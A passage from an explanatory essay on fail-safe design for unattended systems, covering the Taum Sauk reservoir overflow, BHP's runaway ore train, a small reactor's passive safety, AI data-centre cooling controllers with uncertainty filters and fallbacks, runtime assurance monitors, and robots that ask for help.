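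The last safeguard should share no parts with the controller it protects against. Paul (2006), in *Over Pumping Protection Systems*, points out that the three level sensors shared one support, which failed, and warns that such redundancy can give a false sense of security. The backup probes did not depend on the level sensors, but their signals went through the plant's programmable controllers, where changes could disable them. In September 2005, a programming change left two letters out of a signal's name, so the probes could no longer stop one of the two pumps. Nobody had found the mistake, though it had no effect on the night of the overflow because that pump stopped at about 4:40, before the water reached the probes. AmerenUE had no formal procedure for testing such changes.

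### What unattended sites should have now

FERC's *Pumped Storage Hydro-Electric Project Technical Guidance* (2007), written after the breach, recommends a separate protection system that trips the pumps directly, without passing through computers or timers, and that shuts them down if any part of it fails. At Taum Sauk, a broken probe wire would have looked the same as a dry probe, so it would not have stopped the pumps.

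The guidance's preferred safeguard is an open spillway that can carry at least as much water as the pumps deliver, because it works without sensors, power or a decision. The guidance also recommends leaving more room below the rim at remote sites with no caretaker nearby, and calculating how long the water would take to reach the top and how long the dam would then survive. At Taum Sauk, a single pump could raise the water the last foot in about 15 minutes.

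Cabin Creek, a pumped-storage plant in Colorado from the same period, also had no spillway, and its operators once pumped water over the top of its dam. The dam held, which Hendron and colleagues attribute largely to its clean, compacted rock and gentler slope. Much of Taum Sauk's bank, by contrast, was loosely dumped rock mixed with finer material that washed away easily.

Fuel depots have a similar problem when they fill tanks from ships and pipelines. The industry's standard for preventing overfills is the American Petroleum Institute's API 2350, now in its fifth edition. It sorts tanks into categories, and Hazardous Cargo Bulletin describes category 3 as suitable for unattended sites. Category 3 tanks need an automatic gauge and at least one independent overfill prevention system, according to Emerson, which sells such equipment.

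EPA's *Failures of Overfill Prevention at Substantial Harm Oil Facilities* (2024) explains that the fifth edition also requires regular comparisons between the planned and actual levels during a delivery. A competent person or an automatic system must verify that the gauges work and that the fuel is going only into the right tank, and on an unattended site the automatic system has to do this. Much the same comparison of levels could have exposed the loose sensors at Taum Sauk.

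An independent device still has to work when it is needed. In the same month as the Taum Sauk breach, a petrol tank overflowed at a depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the explosion injured 43 people. EPA reports that neither the tank's gauge nor its independent high-level switch was working. FERC's guidance allows pumps to run only while all of the overfill protection works. That rule matters most on an unattended site, where a failed switch could otherwise go unnoticed until the tank overflows.

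## Western Australia, 2018: a stopped train whose brakes released

On 5 November 2018, a loaded train on BHP's iron ore railway in Western Australia lost the connection that controlled its brakes. The fallback worked at first, unlike at Taum Sauk, where none started because the level readings looked normal. An automatic emergency stop halted the train on a slope, but an hour later most of the brakes released, and the train ran for 91 km with nobody aboard.

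The train was 2,860 metres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes, according to *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), the final report by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. It had 268 wagons and four locomotives, two at the front and two in the middle. It had one driver, and once the driver had climbed down, only automatic systems controlled the brakes.

### Two braking systems on every wagon

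A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of a conventional freight train. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure operates a valve on each wagon, which applies the brakes using air from a tank on that wagon. If the pipe breaks, the air escapes and the brakes go on by themselves.

Between 2011 and 2015, BHP added electronic brakes. A cable carried power and commands to a control unit on each wagon, so all the wagons braked at the same moment instead of one after another. This shortened the stopping distance and reduced the forces between wagons. The pipe stayed full of air during braking, which kept the tanks topped up.

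BHP kept the old valves as a backup, so if a wagon's electronic unit switched off, its old valve took over. With the pipe full, that valve released the brakes.

### How the brakes came off

At 3:38 am the train was going downhill at 60 km/h when a connector in the cable came apart, about ten wagons from the front. The lead locomotive triggered emergency braking, and the wagons behind the break, which had lost the locomotive's signal, applied their own brakes. The train stopped at about 3:40 on a 1.5% slope, the steepest on that part of the line.

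The train controller in Perth told the driver to apply the handbrakes, which hold a wagon mechanically. BHP's rules required handbrakes on every wagon on that slope. The driver set the brakes on the front locomotives, left the cab at 3:53 and started working back along the train in the dark.

The driver had not moved the main brake handle to its emergency position. Moving it there would have emptied the pipe, and the old valves would then have kept the brakes on when the electronic units switched off.

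The units behind the break had been running on batteries since 3:38. They followed an American industry standard, S-4200, under which a unit shuts down one hour after it loses both its power supply and the lead locomotive's signal. They shut down at 4:38, and the brakes released on most of the train. The train rolled away about two minutes later, even though the driver had applied more than 100 handbrakes.

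The batteries had not run out, and in BHP's earlier trials units running on battery power began to cut out only after about 11 hours. Australia's rail regulator, quoted by Mining Magazine, said the timed release was meant to preserve battery life. The timed release is harmless on a parked train with an empty pipe, because the old valves hold the brakes on.

### The runaway

The lead locomotive also had a train protection system, which was supposed to stop the train if it moved more than half a metre while parked. It detected the movement and requested braking, but the request went to the electronic brakes through the broken cable. It could reach only the front locomotives and the few wagons ahead of the break, which already had their brakes on. The protection system could not empty the air pipe. Train control set a signal ahead to red, but this only triggered the same request again.

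The controllers then expected the train to stop on the rising track near Woodstock. It reached 162 km/h before the climb slowed it, on a line where loaded trains were limited to 60 km/h. At about 5:09 it went over a public level crossing at 128 km/h. The controllers had told the drivers of three trains further along the line to stop, get out and move to safety. The runaway passed one of those trains at about 130 km/h.

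At about 5:20 they set the points at Turner South so that the train would have to switch tracks at speed. It got there six minutes later, travelling at 144 km/h, and derailed, destroying two locomotives, 245 wagons and 2 km of track. Nobody was hurt. Mining Weekly's *BHP crew applied brakes to wrong ore train before runaway crash* reports that BHP closed part of the line for five days and lost about four million tons of output.

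### A safeguard that depended on memory

BHP had known about the release since March 2017, when another loaded train lost its connection near the same place. Maintenance staff reproduced the fault the next day, and the manufacturer confirmed the 60-minute timer. In April, BHP instructed drivers to move the handle to the emergency position after this kind of stop, without giving a reason or mentioning the timer. The driver of the runaway told investigators that nobody had explained the reason or the timer, and believed that the electronic emergency brake would hold the train.

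After the derailment, BHP reviewed 63 stops of this kind since June 2017. At least 14 had taken more than an hour to fix, so the timer was too short for many ordinary faults. In 9 of those 14, the driver had not moved the handle, and 6 of those 9 trains, including the runaway, had stopped where they could have rolled away. The event recorders had logged the handle's position each time, but BHP was not checking the data systematically.

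The driver had given the correct handle position in a written test ten weeks earlier. The test was poor evidence of what the driver would do from memory at 3:40 in the morning, in a kind of emergency they could not recall having met before. The ATSB criticises BHP for relying on a single procedural step that one omission could defeat.

### How long a safe state has to last

The train stayed in a safe state on the slope for 60 minutes. Whether that was enough depends on how long people would take to secure the train by other means. Looking only at how long people took to answer would be misleading, because a trained driver was aboard when the train stopped and reported the problem straight away.

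The driver applied roughly 110 handbrakes in 45 minutes. At that pace, one person would have needed about 110 minutes to apply all 268. They would have finished around 5:45, slightly after even a two-hour timer would have run out.

A maintenance crew reached the area at 4:22 but started securing the wrong train, an empty one stopped on the next track. If the crew had gone to the right train and worked at the driver's pace, it would have finished shortly after 5:00, which was still too late. BHP's staff also concluded that the crew could not have secured the right train in time.

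A safe state that depends on a battery, a timer or a tank of air must therefore last until someone has noticed the problem, reached the machine and finished the work. The designer should add up these times for a bad night, with a slow crew that goes to the wrong place first. If the safe state cannot last that long, the machine should switch, while it still has enough power, to one that needs no energy.

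BHP's train had several ways to hold its brakes on, and they differed greatly in how long they lasted:

| What holds the train | What it depends on | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic brakes cut off from the lead locomotive, pipe full | A timer | 60 minutes |
| Electronic brakes still in contact but without cable power, pipe full | Batteries | About 11 hours in trials |
| Old air brakes, pipe empty | Air in each wagon's tank | Until the air leaks away |
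| Handbrakes | Nothing, once applied | Indefinitely |

The old air brakes are safer than the electronic ones if the pipe breaks, but they still need air to apply the brakes, so BHP's rules required handbrakes as well.

A spring-applied brake, common on heavy trucks as a parking brake, works the other way round. A strong spring presses the brake on, and compressed air holds it off. If the air leaks out overnight, the brake stays on. But a leak can also stop a vehicle that has nothing else wrong with it (a false trip), and the vehicle can't move again until someone restores the air or releases the spring by hand. That disadvantage is usually acceptable for a vehicle parked on a slope with nobody aboard.

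### Reactors that need no operator for three days

A nuclear reactor is a harder case because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and something has to carry that heat away. Designers therefore specify how long a plant can stay safe without human action, which is sometimes called its grace period.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, plans to build a small reactor called the BWRX-300. According to the company's application, operators would not need to do anything for 72 hours after a design-basis accident, which is one the plant must be designed to withstand. NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, describes how the controls support this.

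To shut the reactor down, the control system cuts power to two small valves, which release the air holding a larger valve closed against a spring. The larger valve opens, and pressurized water drives the control rods into the core. A loss of power has the same effect and also starts the emergency cooling, in which steam from the reactor condenses in tubes that run through a pool of water. The condensed water flows back without pumps, and the pool slowly boils away.

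The main safety controls have batteries that last 72 hours. If the batteries run out, the reactor shuts down and the cooling starts, unless that has already happened. On BHP's train, flat batteries would have released the brakes.

The water in the pools limits how long the cooling lasts. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* puts the supply at about seven days, after which the cooling can continue if someone refills the pools. That is about four days beyond the 72 hours, which could matter if a storm or an earthquake had blocked the roads. These are design figures for a plant that nobody has operated yet, and they do not cover every conceivable accident.

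When the power fails, some parts of the design move to a fixed position, but the valves that can isolate the cooling system from the reactor stay as they are, probably because neither position is always safe. Closing them would stop the cooling, but opening them could let water escape through a broken pipe.

### Who may end a safe state

The BWRX-300 reactor and the train respond to a loss of communication in opposite ways. The reactor has three independent sets of safety controls and shuts down if two of them signal a shutdown. If one set stops receiving messages from another, it counts the missing set as a vote to shut down. The train's wagons released their brakes because they had received no signal for an hour.

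The wagons ahead of the break, a small part of the train, were still in contact with the lead locomotive, which kept their brakes on until someone fixed the fault and reset the system. This was a better rule than the one for the much larger part behind the break, where a timer released the brakes even though the wagons could no longer receive commands.

A timer can reasonably end a safe state if the next state is at least as safe. The lead locomotive still had power, and in conventional mode its brake controller could empty the pipe automatically. BHP could have set it to do this whenever it lost contact with the rear of the train. Drivers would have had to refill the pipe before setting off. But BHP's review found only about four such stops a month, so the delays would probably have cost far less than the derailment.

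BHP made two main changes. Before leaving the cab, drivers must now fill in a form confirming that the handle is in the emergency position and the pipe is empty, and check this with a supervisor by radio. BHP also developed software that gives the train protection system access to all the train's brakes, and was installing it across its locomotives by January 2022. The software is the stronger safeguard because it still works if a driver forgets, although it acts only once the train starts moving.

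The brakes should release only on a deliberate command from someone who has confirmed that something else is holding the train. But a controller can be allowed to switch, without approval, from a hold that will run out to one that lasts longer. It may have to if its energy is limited and help could be a long way off, as with the robotaxis that drained their batteries while waiting in traffic.

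## Google's data centre cooling: an AI controller that discards actions it is unsure of

A data centre's cooling plant cannot stop for long, because the servers keep producing heat. If its controller becomes unreliable, another one has to take over. In 2018 Google and DeepMind, an AI lab also owned by Alphabet, described an AI system that directly controlled the cooling at several Google data centres, with the older control rules kept on site as a fallback.

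A 2016 version had only made recommendations, which the operators checked and carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without them.

### How the system chooses its settings

Every five minutes, the plant sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards any action that it has low confidence in or that would break the operators' safety limits. It sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

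Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, and only one of them needs a person to act at the time:

| Safeguard | Needs a person at the time? |
| --- | --- |
| Discarding low-confidence actions | No |
| Checking each action in the cloud and again on site | No, but operators set the cloud limits in advance |
| Monitoring for broken limits | No |
| Switching to a "neutral state" if the AI breaks a limit | No |
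| Making that switch smoothly, without sudden changes | No |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | No |
| Older on-site rules as a backup | No |
| Human override | Yes |

The local check is useful because it doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. But a fixed limit can't catch a normally acceptable setting that is wrong for the current weather.

Gamble and Gao don't explain what the neutral state is or what happens when the connection to the cloud fails. The older rules run on site, so they could take over without the cloud, provided the local system switches to them when it stops receiving instructions. If it kept the last settings instead, the plant would run on an increasingly outdated decision.

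The human override is a limited safeguard because operators can't always tell a clever action from a mistake. During a tornado watch in the Midwest, the AI changed a plant's settings in a way that seemed counterintuitive to the operators, who realized it was right only after looking more closely (relayed in Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System*, 2018).

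### The filter in detail

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such a filter works. Their controller, BCOOLER, runs the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of large buildings, and they describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its choices by learning from their measured results. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but the filter would work the same way under either label.)

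BCOOLER has ten neural networks with the same design. Each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order, so their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. BCOOLER uses the standard deviation of these predictions, σ, to measure uncertainty.

For each of up to 100,000 candidate actions, the networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 other quantities that have limits, such as water temperatures. If μ is the average prediction for one of these quantities and *u* is its upper limit, BCOOLER keeps the action only if

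μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where α sets how cautious the filter is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. From the actions that pass, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest energy use after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F and that there are two candidate actions:

| | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted energy saving | 12% | 9% |
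| Uncertainty in the saving | 5 points | 1 point |
| Saving after the penalty | 7% | 8% |
| Predicted highest water temperature | 44.2°F | 44.0°F |
| Uncertainty in the temperature | 1.1°F | 0.4°F |
| Temperature after the penalty | 45.3°F | 44.4°F |
| Passes the filter? | No | Yes |

Action A has the larger predicted saving, but the filter removes it because its temperature after the penalty exceeds the limit. Even without the filter, the controller would choose B because its saving after the penalty is larger.

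If the uncertainties are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution, A has a 23% chance of exceeding the limit and B has a 0.6% chance. An action that barely passes has a 16% chance of exceeding it, so α = 1 is not very strict. Luo and colleagues could accept this because their limits on water temperature and similar readings allowed small violations. With α = 3, B would fail too, at 45.2°F. If no other action passed, BCOOLER would have to hand back control, so a stricter filter would also cause more fallbacks.

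In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day at one decision every five minutes, BCOOLER tries a less certain action to learn from it. In these decisions it adds the uncertainty to the predicted saving instead of subtracting it, which would favour A, with 17%, over B, with 10%. But the temperature filter still excludes A, so BCOOLER can experiment with energy use without relaxing its limits on temperature.

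### Handing control back

The older controller in these buildings, a set of rules called the Sequence of Operations, ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch.

Control could return to the older rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff at Google, DeepMind or Trane, the company that provided the building management system, could also switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its choices. After that, Trane had to switch it on again by hand. This arrangement is sensible for an unattended plant because control can return to the trusted rules without human help, and a person is needed only for the riskier change back to BCOOLER.

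BCOOLER sometimes failed to produce an action because some of its limits conflicted, so no action could satisfy them all. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions as well as the 24 on readings, and facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely before. The engineers found the conflicts when BCOOLER produced nothing, and worked with Trane to remove them. These fallbacks were partly false trips, since the plant could be running normally when the limits conflicted.

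### What the savings figures show

Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline when the AI first took direct control, and about 30% below it nine months later. Training data grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples in that time, which may explain some of the improvement. But a comparison with past performance doesn't separate the AI's effect from changes in weather or equipment, and Gamble and Gao don't describe any correction for these.

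Luo and colleagues ran a better test. They tried BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the older rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

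BCOOLER saved 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the older rules beforehand, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high load, and the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings in midsummer might be smaller. It stayed within its limits most of the time, about as often as the older rules did. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight.

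### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. The operator first let it control only four units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The controller ran on a server inside the data centre, so it did not depend on a cloud connection.

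Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% in the air-cooling units and no safety violations. The savings figures exclude the chillers that supply the units with cold water. In one room, the units' energy use fell from about 6.0% of the servers' to about 4.9%, so a saving of 20% equalled only about 1.2% of the servers' electricity.

Two thousand hours without a violation is encouraging, but it can't rule out rare failures. If violations happened independently at a constant rate of one every 28 days, there would still be about a 5% chance of none in that time. The trial also provides little evidence about conditions that did not occur during it.

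Meta has used reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Its system began controlling the airflow at one data centre region in 2021 and cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average (Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024)). According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, so the results may not carry over to them.

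Similar controllers now run industrial plants. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to its existing control system so they could use the plant's safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases. Operators also had to intervene significantly less often, but Yokogawa gives no number.

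Neither these accounts nor those of Google's data centres and BCOOLER report how often the fallback took over. This is a serious omission, because a record without violations could mean either that the AI chose well or that the older controller kept taking over in time to prevent them. A system that relied on those takeovers would perform very differently if the older controller failed. A count of handovers, with the reason for each, would help distinguish the two cases and show whether the uncertainty filter was too strict.

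Better reporting of savings would help too. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticises research that reports accurate predictions without measuring the energy they save.

### Why cooling is a forgiving place to try this

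A small mistake in cooling usually takes a while to cause harm. As an invented example, suppose that the air and equipment in a server room absorb 30 megajoules for every degree Celsius they warm, the servers produce 600 kW of heat, and the room can safely warm by 3°C. If a poor setting leaves the cooling 5% short, the room takes about 50 minutes to reach its limit. In that time, the AI makes about ten more decisions, and the monitor has plenty of opportunity to hand back control.

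If the cooling stops completely, the same room reaches its limit in two and a half minutes, before the AI, which decides every five minutes, makes its next decision. The room can therefore tolerate slightly wrong temperatures but not a plant shutdown. The AI normally chooses targets, such as a water temperature, and leaves simpler controllers to reach them. This helps because those controllers can keep the equipment running between the AI's decisions.

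Switching off a chiller was harder to reverse than other decisions, because BCOOLER's chillers were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. The decision therefore required a two-hour forecast, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues instead set the number of running chillers with rules based on expert knowledge and past data.

The cooling system's biggest advantage is probably its older controller, which ran the plant before the AI arrived. When the AI hands back control, the building stays cool but uses more energy. A false trip loses only the savings the AI would have made until someone switched it on again, so designers of a cooling system can let the AI discard many good actions to avoid one bad one. On the NEAR spacecraft, by contrast, a false trip ended an engine burn and triggered an untested script.

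A fallback can become unreliable if nobody uses it. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the older rules ran the plant every other day, which also tested the handover. A plant that has been under AI control for a year may have new equipment or altered settings that the old rules have never been used with. Scheduled days on the older controller would reveal such problems while staff were available to fix them.

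Large plants often have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly so that one can fail without stopping the cooling. This spare capacity helps least when something affects all the equipment at once, such as extreme heat. Google and Oracle both had cooling failures at London data centres in the heatwave of July 2022, according to IT Brew's *Google and Oracle's London data centers fry in heat wave* (2022). Handing control back to older rules can undo a bad setting, but it can't add capacity to a plant already running at its maximum.

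Extreme heat may also be rare in the training data, so the AI's predictions could be at their worst when the plant has the least room for error.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The filter protects the plant only if the AI is uncertain when it ought to be. In the example above, action B had an estimated uncertainty of 0.4°F. Suppose that in unusual weather the true uncertainty is 2°F, but the networks still agree closely. The chance of exceeding the limit is then 31% instead of 0.6%, and B still passes the filter at 44.4°F.

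The predictions of ten networks can agree and still be wrong, because the networks learn from the same data. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks predicted energy use from the weather and load and made little use of the action, because the older rules had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data. Such networks fitted the data well, but their predictions could agree closely that changing a setting would make no difference, because none of the networks had learned what it did.

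The researchers found this fault, which did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores, by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected, for example when a second chiller switched off at low load. They then restricted the networks to the most relevant inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which contained a wider range of settings. They sometimes accepted lower overall accuracy to get networks that responded correctly to the actions.

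Searching for the best action makes overconfidence more dangerous because the controller picks whichever candidate looks best. If 0.1% of 100,000 candidates have falsely attractive predictions with low uncertainty, there are 100 actions it could wrongly choose. Zhan and colleagues describe a related problem in reinforcement learning from past data, where estimates for unfamiliar situations can be too optimistic and the errors build up during training. On their small test installation, two rival learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

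Collecting more data on ordinary days may do little to improve a model's predictions for rare conditions. In *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) found in a simulated office building that a model trained on years of data still made inaccurate predictions for such conditions. Their controller, CLUE, uses a type of model whose uncertainty grows where data is sparse. It discards any plan whose first action is too uncertain and switches to a default controller if no plans remain. In simulations, it had 12% fewer comfort violations than comparable methods.

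CLUE's designers set its uncertainty threshold by testing it against historical data. That is reasonable for ordinary weather, but data without a heatwave can't show whether the threshold would work in one. Meta tries to fill such gaps by training on simulated conditions that have not yet occurred at its data centres. Ding and colleagues warn that actions that are safe in a simulator may be risky in a real building if the two don't match.

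A controller therefore also needs a check on measured results, whatever the AI predicted. BCOOLER automatically hands control back to the older rules if a measured temperature is well above the limit, even if all ten networks' predictions showed little uncertainty. Engineers using formal methods for switching controllers go further and try to prove that the backup can always take over in time. Luo and colleagues offer no such proof, and BCOOLER's design for keeping readings within limits depends on its predictions being correct.

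Even the measured temperature can be wrong. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, which BCOOLER used to check the 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the supply sensor would read 45°F. This saved energy, and it was correct if the supply sensor was accurate. If that sensor instead read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and neither the filter nor the automatic handback would have detected the violation. A fixed chiller setting of 45°F would have kept the water within the limit in both cases, but would have used more energy.

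## Backup controllers and learning when to ask for help

A cooling controller can wait until a temperature is over its limit before it hands back control, but a car must hand over to a more careful controller before it hits a wall. For machines like that, engineers use runtime assurance, in which a simple backup takes over while it can still prevent the harm. A backup can keep a robot out of physical danger, but it can't work out which of two bowls the robot's owner meant. Other researchers have therefore studied when a machine should ask a person, and what they can prove about a machine that asks only some of the time.

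### Switching before the danger

Runtime assurance uses two controllers. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The backup does something much simpler, such as braking or levelling the wings, so engineers can verify it. In the Simplex version, a monitor predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the machine. Under the rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the machine follows that command if the predicted state is safe and otherwise follows the backup. A Simplex monitor therefore discards actions from which the backup could not recover, unlike Google's cooling filter, which discards actions whose outcome is uncertain.

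A state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. They define the safe set as the states from which a given controller will keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. In a Simplex design, these are the states from which the backup can recover, and a stronger backup makes the set larger.

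For a car heading straight at a wall, the recoverable region has a simple formula. If the car's speed is *v*, its braking deceleration is *a* and the wall is at distance *d*, the car can still stop when

*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. It needs 40 metres to stop and covers 10 metres between decisions.

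| Distance to the wall | If it brakes now | If it brakes at the next decision | What the monitor should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | Stops 20 m short | Stops 10 m short | Leave the primary in control |
| 45 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits the wall at 25 km/h | Switch to the backup |
| 35 m | Hits the wall at 25 km/h | Hits the wall at 44 km/h | Too late |

At 45 metres the car has broken no limit and could still stop. But the monitor has to switch if the primary controller commands the car to hold its speed, because the car would be outside the region by the next decision.

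Few machines have such a simple formula. Engineers can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state and check that it reaches a condition the machine can maintain. For a car, this may be standing still in a safe place. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

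Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue by such a system in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet understood the danger immediately but could not fly the student's aircraft, and radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

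The main practical benefit is that engineers need to verify only the backup and the switching rule, so they can replace the primary controller without repeating that work. But their proof applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. If a wet road limits the car above to braking at 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would leave the primary in control at 60 metres, when the car could no longer stop before the wall.

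Engineers can allow for such errors by shrinking the region, but this causes more false trips. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid some of this caution by using several backups. The system works out a safe region for the current context while the machine is running, and it can switch between backups during a recovery. In tests, it stayed safe under injected faults and protected a robot whose primary controller had learned by imitation.

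### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A vehicle can drive safely and still make its mission impossible, for example by using so much fuel that it can't reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) added a monitor to prevent this. In simulation, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget while the researchers injected faults into its route commands. The monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would make the driving unsafe or the mission impossible.

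The car completed 73% of its missions with this monitor and 44% without one, over 108 runs each. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. Another monitor checked whether the mission was still feasible, but only in the car's current state. It detected faults in 41% of runs, yet the success rate stayed at 44%, apparently because it usually detected them too late.

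Looking one step ahead raised success to only 52% and triggered the fallback about 17 times per run. Looking four steps ahead gave 72% success with about five fallbacks per run, and looking further ahead added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of workable commands and the eight-step monitor rejected 2%. These two rates appear to be averages over only six runs, so the difference between them may be chance.

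Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed missions and found that the fallback had activated in every one. In 24 of them, the car also failed to drive safely. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which evidently wasn't enough in dense traffic. A better monitor would help little if the backup can't recover from the states in which it takes over.

### A robot that asks when two answers are plausible

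Someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can pick up either without breaking any limit on speed or distance, so a Simplex monitor of its movements would allow both. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system built for this kind of ambiguity. A language model proposes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds a fifth option for "none of these", and the model scores all five. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

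The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past scores to guarantee how often it will include the right answer. The researchers collected 400 example situations with known right answers and recorded the score that the model gave each right answer. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold so that 341 of the 400 right answers pass. If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore passes with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. (Ren and colleagues used a somewhat stricter threshold, to be 99% confident that an unlucky set of examples had not misled them.)

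Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, it picks up the plastic bowl. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, because a worse model leaves more options above the threshold and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM 2 and in 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5.

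Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule that keeps adding options until their scores reach a chosen total. They tuned the simpler rule to make plans as good as KnowNo's.

| Task and method | Target | Tasks completed | Runs in which the robot asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting toy food, simpler rule | None guaranteed | 72% | 100% |
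| Sorting toy food, never asks | None | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | None guaranteed | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | None | 51% | 0% |

The kitchen robot's plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot missed its target because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not the robot's ability to carry it out.

The guarantee also assumes that a person always answers and answers correctly. Nothing in the set-up changes while the robot waits, which is realistic for an arm beside a table but not for a car in traffic. If nobody had answered in the kitchen, the robot could have finished at most the 33% of tasks in which it had no question, fewer than the 51% it finished when it never asked. Assuming it succeeds equally often with and without a question, it would need answers to about half its questions to match that 51%.

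Leaving a task unfinished may be much better than putting a metal bowl in a microwave, so asking can still be the right policy on an unattended site. But a designer who expects few answers should reserve questions for choices that could do harm. The designer also should not rely on the 85% figure during an anomaly, which is unlikely to resemble the situations used to set the threshold.

### Why a small risk at every step is too much

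An error rate of 15% is tolerable only if someone can correct the errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learning when a single mistake can be impossible to undo. At each step, the learning controller, or agent, either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The mentor need not be perfect, only safe enough to imitate. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all steps.

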